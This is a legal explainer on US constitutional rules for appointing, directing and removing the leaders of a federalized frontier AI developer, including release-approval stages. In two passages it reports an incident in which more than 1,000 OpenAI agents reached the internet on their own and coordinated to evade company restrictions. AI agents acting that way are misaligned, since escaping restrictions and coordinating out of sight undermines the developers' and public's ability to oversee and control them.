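# Who could lawfully run a federalized AI developer: appointment and removal rules under the US Constitution

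## What would a federalized AI developer look like?

A federalized AI developer is an organization that builds frontier AI models (those at or near the limit of current capability) and that the United States government has seized, bought control of or created. As of December 2026, no leading American developer has been federalized. But in 2026 the defense secretary threatened to compel one developer to supply the military on the government's terms, the President talked of taking shares in several, and members of Congress introduced bills to take half the industry's stock or to put it under a new department.

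Any of these plans, carried far enough, would put a person or board in charge of the developer. They would hire and fire staff, decide what to train, and make the release decision, meaning the final decision to put a model into use inside or outside government. The US Constitution restricts who may appoint and dismiss these people, and how the restrictions apply depends on how the developer is organized.

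### Five forms

The simplest form is a federal agency. Congress would create either a department under a single secretary or a multimember commission whose members vote and usually serve fixed, staggered terms. The developer's researchers would become federal staff. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the extreme case, a single project under direct government control that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

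A government corporation is a corporation that the federal government creates or controls to run an enterprise. The usual example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which has sold electricity since the 1930s. The President nominates its nine directors, the Senate confirms them, and the directors choose the chief executive. Congress tends to use this form for bodies that have customers and revenue and need to buy and hire faster than a department can, and an AI company fits that description fairly well.

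Under a seizure order, a private company keeps its owners and most of its staff while the government takes control of the business, normally for the length of an emergency. The government then appoints an operating manager, often the company's own president, as the commerce secretary did with the steel companies in 1952. (The Supreme Court ended that seizure within two months, because no statute authorized it.)

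The government can also leave a company private and buy or demand a stake in it, with the right to name some of the directors. Sometimes it takes only a single "golden share", which carries a veto over specified decisions. The Trump administration took one in US Steel as a condition of its merger with Nippon Steel. It has since taken direct equity positions in more than a dozen companies, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a free-market policy institute.

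Finally, the government can own a laboratory and pay a private contractor to manage it. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories work this way. According to its *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* page, the department already plans to use data from across those laboratories to build foundation models (large general-purpose models that users adapt to particular tasks) under a "Scientific Superintelligence Lab."

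A company can take more than one of these forms over time. It might first be run by its existing chief executive under a seizure order, then become a government corporation with a board once Congress had time to legislate.

### The proposals and disputes of 2026

The February dispute concerned Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth warned that the government would otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute for steering private industry toward national defense.

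*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguished two kinds of power in the Act. Agencies routinely use the priority power, which moves government orders to the front of a company's queue. The powers to allocate goods and services and to make a company accept a contract go much further, and courts have hardly tested them. Whether the government could use them to override Anthropic's restrictions depended on whether Claude without the restrictions was the same product on new terms or a product the company did not sell. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government on this question. An order to retrain the model to remove its built-in limits looked much more like a demand for a new product.

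None of these powers puts a federal manager in charge of the company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the Act might authorize centralizing development, but if lawyers can dispute whether the Act overrides a contract term, it is a weak basis for taking over the company. The extension in force in February also ran only through September 2026, so any later order would depend on a renewal.

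On June 5, President Trump told reporters that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Two weeks later, the White House had not disclosed how much it wanted to own or how it would use the stake, according to Fortune (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the equity to fund Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. It was also not publicly known who would vote the shares, which is what matters for control.

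Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed one model on June 18. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax, payable in newly issued stock, on AI and advanced robotics companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts. A company with 100 shares outstanding would issue 100 more to the Treasury, leaving the Treasury and the existing shareholders with half the company each.

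An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the President would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would vote the shares to block decisions it judged harmful and would designate people to sit on each company's board. American Action Forum notes that, unusually, these board members would have to advance the commission's goals even against the company's financial interests, and that shareholders could not hold them liable for doing so. The bill would therefore create two layers of government-chosen leaders, with only the commissioners subject to Senate confirmation. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it had no cosponsors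 when Sanders introduced it.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the broadest measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Work on systems whose training used 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations would stop until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Developers and sellers of advanced AI would then have to obtain a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Advanced systems would also need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

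The department would regulate developers rather than own one, but its power to grant charters and approve deployments would give it much of the control an owner would want. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a cabinet-level agency with an advisory board of AI experts but includes nothing on who would choose its head. The Constitution would require the president to nominate the head of a cabinet department and the Senate to confirm the nominee. A separate House bill of June 15, which also had no cosponsors, would establish a similar department. Its entry in a science-policy tracker, AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), gives no detail on leadership either.

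Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass in the Congress then sitting. In November, Casar named a "skinny bill" as a priority for the next Congress. That bill would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

### The argument over government control

Sen. Bernie Sanders argues for public ownership on the grounds that companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the returns and have a say in the pace of development. The case for federal supervision is based more on safety. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cited an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

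American Action Forum objects on economic grounds. It argues that once the government owns half of every large developer, customers and suppliers will ask who has the best relationship with the White House instead of who has the best product, and the companies will use their federal directors to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. Private directors may also hold back their views for fear of retaliation. And a single commission instructing directors at every competing firm could lead the firms to coordinate. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust statute, already bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The Sanders bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitive conduct, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the directors have the same goals. The concern about coordination seems the strongest, since it does not depend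 on anyone behaving badly. It applies less to a takeover of one company, which would leave the others as competitors.

Another complaint concerns the discretion that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could give its enforcers. The Act would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves say current models can do that. If the text covers systems already in use, which ones are illegal in practice will depend heavily on who enforces it.

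Some critics prefer rules to ownership or compulsion. Rozenshtein wants Congress to legislate on military AI so that the Pentagon has no reason to threaten anyone. Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, prefers independent verification of AI systems to an independent federal regulator.

### Appointing, directing and removing

Under the Constitution, Congress makes the laws, the President holds the executive power to carry them out, and the courts decide cases. Congress could create a federalized developer, fund it and set its purposes in detail. Running it would mostly mean carrying out the statute that created it, so the people who ran it would belong in the executive branch.

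The Appointments Clause in Article II of the Constitution governs how officers of the United States are chosen. An officer is someone who holds a continuing federal position with significant authority. Principal officers must be nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. Inferior officers, whom a superior directs, are appointed the same way unless Congress passes a law letting the President alone, a court, or the head of a department appoint them. Congress itself cannot appoint officers, and neither can a company's shareholders or outgoing management. Federal workers without significant authority are employees, and the clause does not apply to them.

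In a private AI company, the board picks the chief executive and the federal government has no say. If the government takes over the company and the chief executive, in the same office, begins to exercise federal authority, the board's choice may no longer be enough to make the appointment lawful.

Appointment determines who gets the job, direction means giving orders to the person who holds it, and removal means ending that person's tenure. Suppose the President wants to hold back a new model and the official in charge of releases wants to release it. If the President can dismiss the official at will, for any reason or none, the President will usually prevail. If the official has for-cause protection, a statutory rule that allows dismissal only for stated reasons, the official may realistically be able to refuse. Having one of these powers does not always bring the others. The President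 appoints the governors of the Federal Reserve but cannot dismiss them at will, and ordinary civil servants take daily orders from superiors who need grounds to fire them.

The usual statutory grounds for removal are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Presidential Review*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2021) argued that the President's authority over independent agencies depended first on that phrase, not on the Constitution. They read it as allowing the President to review an agency's conduct, with a remedy when officials fail in their legal duties. Much of the law behind that argument has since changed. The Constitution's text covers appointment but, apart from impeachment, not removal, so judges have inferred the law of removal from the executive power and can change it. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect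 the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from removal at will.

### The example corporation

It helps to have one design on which to try these rules. Suppose Congress seizes a frontier developer and charters a Federal AI Corporation to run it. The corporation is hypothetical, though nearly all its parts have models in existing agencies, past seizures or the 2026 proposals. Its statute provides as follows:

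- Seven directors govern it. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them, for staggered seven-year terms.
- The directors have for-cause protection, and no more than four may belong to one political party.
- The board hires the chief executive.
- A release director makes the release decisions.
- An inspector general, an internal watchdog, audits the corporation and investigates misconduct.
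- Three executives of the seized company stay on in their jobs.
- The corporation licenses rival developers, which may not build frontier models without its permission.

The staggered terms are meant to slow any one President's influence. One seat falls vacant each year, so a President who waited for terms to expire would not fill a fourth seat, and so have named a majority, until the last year of a four-year term. The party limit ensures that at least three members of a full board come from outside the party with the most seats. The three executives would stay because few people know how to run a frontier developer, and most of them already work at one.

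The licensing power fits a corporation least well. A corporation that competes with the companies it licenses has a commercial reason to deny them licenses, which is a more acute version of American Action Forum's concern about favoritism. Licensing also gives the directors power over people outside the corporation, which goes well beyond managing a business.

In 2020, there was a precedent for almost every item on the list. Some of these items are now unlawful and others are legally doubtful, as discussed in the following sections.

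## Which of its leaders would be officers of the United States?

The designers of the Federal AI Corporation would have to work out which of its people are officers before deciding who may appoint them. Courts look at the position itself and at what its holder has the legal power to do, so Congress cannot settle the question by choosing a label.

### The two-part test

Under the current test, which the Supreme Court stated in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an officer must hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority under the laws of the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, gives the same test. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), the Justice Department's guidance to executive agencies, also gives this test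 and adds that the position must be part of the federal government in the constitutional sense.

The requirement of a continuing position goes back to *United States v. Germaine* (1879). The government had hired surgeons to perform periodic medical examinations, and the Court held that they were not officers because their duties were occasional and temporary. In *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), the Court found that the Tax Court's special trial judges held continuing positions, unlike the special masters whom courts hire from time to time. The judges in *Lucia*, who heard cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, had career appointments, and a statute set out their duties and pay.

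A temporary position can still be an office. Otherwise Congress could turn the Attorney General into a non-officer by making the post expire and renewing it every year. An emergency law that put someone in charge of a seized AI company for twelve months and then for another twelve would meet the same objection. The Office of Legal Counsel considers whether the duties would pass to a successor if the holder left, how long the position is likely to last, and whether the work is more than incidental to the government's operations.

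The phrase "significant authority" comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. The Court held that the commissioners had to be officers to make rules, issue advisory opinions, decide who was eligible for public funds and sue to enforce the law. They could gather information and investigate without being officers, since Congress could give that work to one of its own committees. *Freytag* and *Lucia* extended the idea to people who run hearings and rule on evidence, but the Court has declined to define the phrase more exactly.

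People who only help a superior use the superior's powers are generally not officers. Deputy marshals make arrests and line prosecutors argue the government's cases, yet the executive branch treats both as employees because their discretion is narrow and the law gives the power to their superiors. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would treat every civil official responsible for an ongoing statutory duty as an officer. The Office rejected that reading, partly because it could cover much of the federal workforce. At a federalized developer, it might make many middle managers officers.

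### "Sovereign" and "significant" authority

*Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, defines an officer as someone in a continuing position to whom the law delegates part of the government's sovereign power. The Office defined this as power to bind third parties, or the government itself, for the public benefit. Its examples included issuing regulations, granting licenses, signing government contracts, handling public money, negotiating with other countries and commanding military force. The Office thought that some management of government property might be merely "proprietary", the kind of thing any owner does.

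In 2025 the Office maintained that the two formulas had always meant the same thing, but read literally, they can give different answers. A deputy marshal making an arrest uses sovereign power, but not enough of it to be significant. At an AI developer, the head of training might decide which dangerous abilities to remove from the next model. That decision might matter more than most federal regulations, but it binds nobody outside the developer. The head of training is therefore an officer if "significant" means important, but probably an employee if the job must carry sovereign power.

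Under *Buckley*, an officer's authority must also arise "pursuant to the laws of the United States", and the Court allowed people who are not officers to do work sufficiently removed from administering and enforcing public law. Technical importance alone therefore seems insufficient to make someone an officer. The harder question is whether building models becomes the administration of public law once Congress has chartered a corporation to do it.

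### When a corporation is part of the government

Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, is the best test case for these rules. Congress created it in 1970 as a for-profit company and declared by statute that it was not a government agency. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak for refusing to display his political work in New York's Penn Station. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak despite the disclaimer, because Congress had created the company by special law to pursue public goals and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

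In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together. The standards required at least 80 to 95 percent of passenger trains to be on time, depending on the route and year. Amtrak runs mostly on track that freight railroads own, and a freight railroad that failed to give passenger trains priority risked an investigation and damages payable to Amtrak. The freight railroads sued, and in 2013 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress could not give such power to a private company.

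In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government because the government controlled it in practice. The transportation secretary held most of Amtrak's stock and sat on its nine-member board, and the President appointed seven of the other directors with the Senate's consent. Congress set the company's goals, required at least one of its routes and had given it more than $41 billion in subsidies.

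Justice Samuel Alito agreed, and noted in a concurrence that the result was awkward for Amtrak. Officers must swear an oath to support the Constitution and receive a commission from the President, but the railroads had said that Amtrak's directors took no such oath, and the government did not reply.

Alito was more worried about Amtrak's president, whom the other eight directors chose and who then sat on the board with them. The government argued that the president was only an inferior officer because the board could dismiss the president at any time. Alito answered that someone who can break a tie is hardly inferior, and that the directors who win a tie-breaking vote will not demand the president's dismissal. He also doubted that Amtrak was a "department" whose head may appoint inferior officers, because it might be subordinate to the Department of Transportation. The Federal AI Corporation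 avoids the tie-breaking problem because its chief executive has no seat on the board. Congress could avoid the department problem by keeping the corporation outside every existing department.

More recent cases have mostly come from the Trump administration's efforts to shrink or close chartered bodies. The closest parallel to the example corporation is the Inter-American Foundation, a government corporation that makes development grants in Latin America and the Caribbean. The President appoints its directors with the Senate's consent, and they hire its chief executive. In *Aviel v. Gor* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the foundation's chief executive, whom the White House had tried to dismiss. The court's order also declared that nobody may join the board except as Article II allows.

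At an earlier stage of the case, Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit reasoned that only the board could remove the chief executive, relying on the rule for inferior officers appointed by a department head. The Foundation does not regulate anyone, so the case suggests that control over public grants is enough to bring a corporation's leaders under the Appointments Clause.

A judge on the same district court applied the clause to the US African Development Foundation in *Rural Development Innovations Limited v. Marocco* (2026). Without Senate approval, President Trump had installed an acting chair, who then took over as the foundation's president and ended nearly all its jobs, grants and contracts. The judge had found in 2025 that the appointment was probably unlawful. In a preliminary ruling, the D.C. Circuit (2025) also treated the US Institute of Peace, a nonprofit corporation, as part of the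 government and found that it exercised substantial executive power.

The dispute over the Corporation for Public Broadcasting could have produced a ruling the other way. Under the corporation's statute, board members are not federal officers by reason of their seats. After President Trump dismissed three of them, the corporation argued that it was a private body beyond the President's power. The Justice Department sued the three for staying on and treated their seats as federal offices. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump*, the judge declined to protect them in June 2025, partly because he thought Congress had probably meant the President to have some control. But he left the corporation's legal status open, as Bloomberg Law's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Fails to Stop Firings* (2025) reported. Congress then withdrew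 the corporation's funding, and the judge dismissed the case as moot in January 2026.

### Commercial and governmental powers

A director of a government corporation is still an officer only if the position carries significant authority, and much of what an AI developer does looks like ordinary business. Private companies train models and sell access to them without any power from the state. The 2007 opinion gives some support to the argument that such work doesn't involve significant authority, citing *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928), in which the Supreme Court described voting government-owned shares as proprietary. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the justices noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive or even sovereign power.

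The argument that directors with purely commercial duties are not officers is weaker for a frontier developer than for most businesses. A frontier developer's directors would commit very large sums of public money to chips and electricity, and the 2007 opinion treats authority over public money and government contracts as sovereign. They would therefore probably be officers, though a court could disagree.

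Giving the developer's leaders powers that no private company has would remove most of the doubt about whether they are officers. In *Slaughter* the Court identified three powers that made the Federal Trade Commission's work executive: making binding rules, deciding cases in-house, and suing on behalf of the United States. A board that sets the conditions for building frontier models, and refuses permission to companies that do not meet them, comes very close to making binding rules and deciding cases.

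The same would be true if Congress let the corporation demand training data from other companies. *Buckley* treated gathering information as a lesser power, but the Court had in mind information that helps Congress legislate, whereas these demands would take something valuable from outsiders to build a product.

Contractors can sell weapons or AI models to the armed forces without becoming officers. A director who decides on behalf of the United States which forces may use a model, and for what, comes much closer to exercising military command. The 2007 opinion treats command as sovereign authority even when the commander is not carrying out a statute.

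### Regulating one's own competitors

Proper appointments alone would not make the example corporation's licensing power constitutional. When the Amtrak case returned to the D.C. Circuit, Judge Brown (2016), in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, held that the 2008 law violated due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair legal treatment. The court relied on *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. It took from that case the rule that a business with its own financial interest may not regulate its competitors. Amtrak had a statutory duty to maximize its revenue and competed with the freight railroads for time on the same track.

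The government replied that Amtrak also had public duties and worked under federal supervision. Brown rejected both points. Private companies still pursue profit while obeying pollution and disability laws, and supervision would not have made the coal law constitutional. The Federal Railroad Administration could not hold Amtrak back either, because an arbitrator would settle any deadlock between them. The court also held that the law's method of choosing the arbitrator violated the Appointments Clause. It did not decide whether a board with only some presidential appointees may regulate. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit struck out the arbitration provision and let the rest of the scheme stand, because without arbitration the Railroad Administration could refuse whatever Amtrak proposed.

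The Federal AI Corporation would be in a weaker legal position than Amtrak was, because it would compete with its licensees for customers, chips and researchers, and no other agency would have to agree to its decisions. Its best defense would be a charter that did not require it to make money, because Brown contrasted Amtrak with ordinary government bodies that aim only to cover their costs. It would be safer for Congress to give licensing to a separate agency.

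### Directors chosen through government shares

The government can also choose directors without creating a corporation. Its golden share in US Steel includes the right to appoint one director. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel, but without a board seat, and it promised to vote with the company's directors on most matters.

That US Steel director is almost certainly not an officer, although the government chooses them, because the position belongs to a private company that Congress did not create and the government does not appoint most of its board. The same reasoning would apply to the directors that the commission in Sanders's wealth-fund bill would place at AI companies, since the Treasury would own half of each company, short of a majority. The commissioners themselves would be officers because they would hold continuing federal positions and decide how the government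 used its shares.

*Springer* shows why it matters who votes the shares, even if voting them is only an act of ownership. The Philippine legislature had tried to choose who would vote the government's stock in a company, and the Court held that it could not, whether or not those people were officers in the strict sense. So Congress could not gain a say in a federalized developer by choosing who votes the government's shares.

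A full buyout is harder to classify. If the Treasury bought every share of a frontier developer and left it as a state-chartered corporation, Congress would not have created the company. The Court relied partly on Congress's creation of Amtrak in *Lebron*, and contrasted Amtrak with a private company whose stock comes under federal control for a time. But in its 2015 decision the Court put practical control ahead of form, and in 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel warned that the *Lebron* wording may not suit every case. A court would probably treat the developer as part of the government if the government meant to keep it and a statute set its mission. After a short rescue, its directors would be more likely to remain private.

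### The positions in the example corporation

Congress charters the Federal AI Corporation and the President appoints its whole board, so it is clearly part of the government. Whether its leaders are officers of the United States therefore depends only on the duties and permanence of each position.

| Position | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven directors | Officers | Seven-year seats with power over licenses and public money |
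| Chief executive | Officer | Permanent head of operations, as at the Inter-American Foundation |
| Release director | Officer | Permanent position with the final say on putting a model into use |
| Inspector general | Doubtful, probably an officer | Auditing may not be enough, but compelling evidence probably is |
| Three retained executives | Doubtful | Depends on what each can commit the corporation to |
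| Licensing staff | Doubtful | Officers if they rule on applications, employees if they only recommend |
| Researchers, engineers and sales staff | Employees | No legal power of their own over outsiders |

Of the three positions marked as officers, the release director is the easiest to dispute, because private companies release products every day. But this person would decide for the government whether a model with military uses reaches the public or the armed forces. Letting the board review these decisions would not make the release director an employee, since the judges in *Lucia* were officers even though the Securities and Exchange Commission could review their rulings.

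An inspector general who only audited accounts and wrote reports would be doing investigative work that *Buckley* allows non-officers to do. Federal inspectors general usually also have subpoena power, and Congress would almost certainly want this one to be able to obtain documents from an unwilling chief executive.

Each retained executive needs a separate answer. A head of research who reports to the chief executive is probably an employee, despite having more influence over the models than most of the directors. A finance chief who can sign for a billion-dollar chip order is probably an officer. An executive whose post was designed for one person and would end when that person left could argue that it was not a continuing position. That argument would be difficult to make if the same job had existed before the seizure and somebody else would have to do it after the executive left. In doubtful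 cases, Congress would do better to have the executive appointed as an officer. An unnecessary appointment would do little harm, but if the executive was not appointed and a court later decided that an appointment was required, everything the executive had signed would be open to challenge.

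## Who must sign off on releasing a model?

The release director of the Federal AI Corporation is almost certainly an officer, but whether the Senate has to confirm the appointment depends on whether the director is a principal or an inferior officer. The Constitution defines neither term, so the Supreme Court has distinguished them case by case. Its decisions have come to depend less on how important an official's work is and more on whether a Senate-confirmed official can control it.

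### From limited duties to supervision

In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed by a panel of judges to investigate senior officials, was an inferior officer. Alexia Morrison was investigating whether Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, had given false testimony to Congress. The Court considered her an inferior officer, even though she had nearly all the powers of the Justice Department within that case, because the Attorney General could dismiss her, she could pursue only the matter the judges had assigned to her, and her office would end when she finished. The Attorney General could dismiss her only for good cause, a restriction the Court also upheld.

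A release director would do badly on most of those points, because the post is permanent and covers every model the corporation builds. But the Court changed its emphasis in *Edmond v. United States* (1997). The case concerned civilian judges on a military appeals court that had upheld the court-martial convictions of several Coast Guard members. The transportation secretary had appointed the judges without Senate confirmation. They reviewed the most serious sentences, including death, and could weigh the evidence afresh. Their posts were not temporary or narrow in scope, as the one in *Morrison* was.

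Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, accepted that the judges' work was important but held that they were inferior officers. An inferior officer, he wrote, is one whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by people whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed. The Judge Advocate General, the Coast Guard's chief lawyer, wrote the court's rules and could take a judge off the court without giving a reason, but could not interfere in a case or reverse a decision. A higher military court, also part of the executive branch, could reverse the judges' decisions. So the judges could not give a final decision for the United States unless other executive officers allowed it.

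Justice Souter agreed with the result but thought that having a superior was necessary, not sufficient, for an officer to be inferior. He would also have looked at the officer's duties, and suggested that the Solicitor General, who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court, might be a principal officer despite working under the Attorney General. His approach would make a release director much harder to classify as inferior, since few federal officials would make such consequential decisions. The majority's approach has prevailed in later cases.

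*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that Congress had created to inspect, investigate and discipline the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed its members. The Supreme Court first struck down the members' double layer of protection from dismissal. Because the SEC could then dismiss them at will, the Court readily found that they were inferior officers, even though the SEC could not order them to start an investigation. It also held that the SEC's commissioners, acting jointly as the head of a department, could appoint the members. The seven directors of the Federal AI Corporation could probably appoint a release director in the same way if the corporation counted as its own department.

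### Who has the final word

In *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges had too much final authority for the way they were appointed, even though they had plenty of supervision. Arthrex, a medical device company, held a patent on a device for reattaching soft tissue to bone. A competitor asked the Patent and Trademark Office to reconsider the patent, and three of the office's more than 200 administrative patent judges found it invalid. The commerce secretary had appointed the judges without Senate confirmation. The office's Director, whom the Senate had confirmed, set their pay, wrote their procedures and chose who heard each case, but could not reverse their decisions. Once the judges had ruled and any court appeal was over, the Director had to issue a certificate carrying out their decision.

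The Court held by five votes to four that officers with this kind of appointment could not make decisions that no superior in the executive branch could review. The government's lawyers had listed indirect ways for the Director to get the desired result, such as picking sympathetic judges or adding more of them for a rehearing. Chief Justice Roberts thought this made things worse, because the parties would get neither an impartial decision by experts nor one for which an accountable official had openly taken responsibility. A corporation chair who arranged a release by packing the safety panel would be open to the same criticism. The Court's remedy was to let the Director review the judges' decisions.

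Roberts limited the ruling to adjudication, or deciding disputes between parties, and said that many decisions by inferior officers do not commit the executive branch in this way. Choosing to release a model is not adjudication. Thomas (2021), dissenting in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.*, asked whether the principle would also require a principal officer's approval before a line prosecutor offers a plea deal or an FBI agent uses deadly force in an emergency. The same question would arise for small decisions at an AI developer, because it may update a model many times after the first release, and each update is final in the sense that people start using it.

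In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the test to a job more like the release director's. The US Preventive Services Task Force consists of 16 volunteer medical experts who grade services such as cancer screening. Since 2010, most health insurers have had to cover any service with an A or B grade at no cost to the patient. A Texas wellness business and others who objected to the requirement argued that the members were principal officers, whom the health secretary could not appoint alone.

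The Court disagreed, by six votes to three. The secretary could dismiss the members at will, and could also review a recommendation and block it during the year or more before it bound insurers. In that time the secretary could replace members who refused to reconsider. The challengers could not name any executive officer whom the courts had treated as a principal officer despite being removable at will by someone other than the President. The Court did not decide whether the power to dismiss the members would have been enough by itself to make them inferior officers.

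Two other parts of the ruling would help anyone drafting an AI charter. The statute called the Task Force "independent", but the Court held that this word alone does not protect its members from dismissal. The Court also held that a superior need not be able to make a subordinate act, as long as the superior can block the action, so the secretary's power to block an A grade was enough.

As a working rule, an inferior officer needs a Senate-confirmed superior who can supervise the work, and a decision that no principal officer can review is the clearest sign of a problem. Under the current charter, the release director "makes the release decisions", with no provision for review. If the board appointed that person, a court could well find the arrangement unlawful. *Arthrex* does not strictly require that result, but *Braidwood* relied on the same reasoning for a body that doesn't decide cases.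 The Senate does not confirm the chief executive either, so review by the chief executive would fix the problem only if the directors could review the decision in turn.

Congress should also state the review power explicitly in statute. In *Braidwood*, the majority relied on several statutes and a 1966 reorganization plan for the secretary's authority, and three justices thought those provisions did not cover the Task Force.

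### The stages of a release

"Release" covers several decisions with different consequences. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI divided the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When staff start using it, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

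A federalized developer would need to divide external deployment into further categories, because a trial with a few hospitals and a model for the armed forces carry very different legal and practical stakes.

| Stage | What the decision allows | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The corporation's staff use the model | Release director, with the board able to step in |
| Limited access | Selected outsiders use it under contract | Release director, subject to board review |
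| Public release | Anyone can use it on the corporation's servers | Release director, after a period in which the board can block it |
| Release of weights | Anyone can copy the model and run it | The board, by a recorded vote |
| Military use | The armed forces use it for stated purposes | The defense secretary, after the corporation clears the model |

Internal use is closest to ordinary management. It binds nobody outside the developer, and a court would probably let an inferior officer approve it with only general supervision. It can still do harm. For example, the OpenAI agents that reached the internet on their own did so from inside the company. Limited access raises a different issue because someone must choose which companies get a valuable product first, and those left out will want to know who is accountable for the choice.

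The corporation can withdraw a released model as long as it runs only on the corporation's own servers, so a board that intervened late could still limit the damage. But once outsiders have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall them. Dismissing the release director afterward would not undo the release, just as dismissing a patent judge would not have revived Arthrex's patent. I would not leave the decision to release weights to an inferior officer, even if the Constitution allows it.

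For military use, the appointment question is easy, because the Senate confirms the defense secretary. It is less clear whether the release director could refuse to clear a model that the Pentagon wanted. *Braidwood* allows an inferior officer to decline to act, partly because insurers can still choose whether to cover a service when the Task Force recommends nothing. Withholding a model from the armed forces would restrain the government itself, so a court would probably be less tolerant of it.

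Some of the most important approvals come before any release. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level at which its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for deployment. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). If Congress required the board's review only for public release, the board could miss the decision to keep training a model like Astra.

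Stopping a model need not require the same approval as releasing one. OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, faster than any board could vote. Congress could safely give fairly junior staff the power to stop a model, since their superiors can review the order afterward and let the work resume.

Under OpenAI's internal procedure, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In *Braidwood*, the Court approved much the same sequence, in which experts make the initial decision and an accountable official makes the final one. OpenAI's procedure could continue after a federal takeover as long as a confirmed official had the power to approve or reject the recommendations.

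### Three designs for the release director

Congress could make the release director a principal officer, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The director's decision could then be final, so a release would need only one signature. But the Court noted in *Braidwood* that confirmation can be lengthy and can keep the executive branch from filling offices promptly, and a long vacancy would badly disrupt a developer that ships models every few months. Confirmation also does little to protect technical judgment, because the President would choose the director and, after *Slaughter*, could probably dismiss them at will, even over an unwelcome safety finding.

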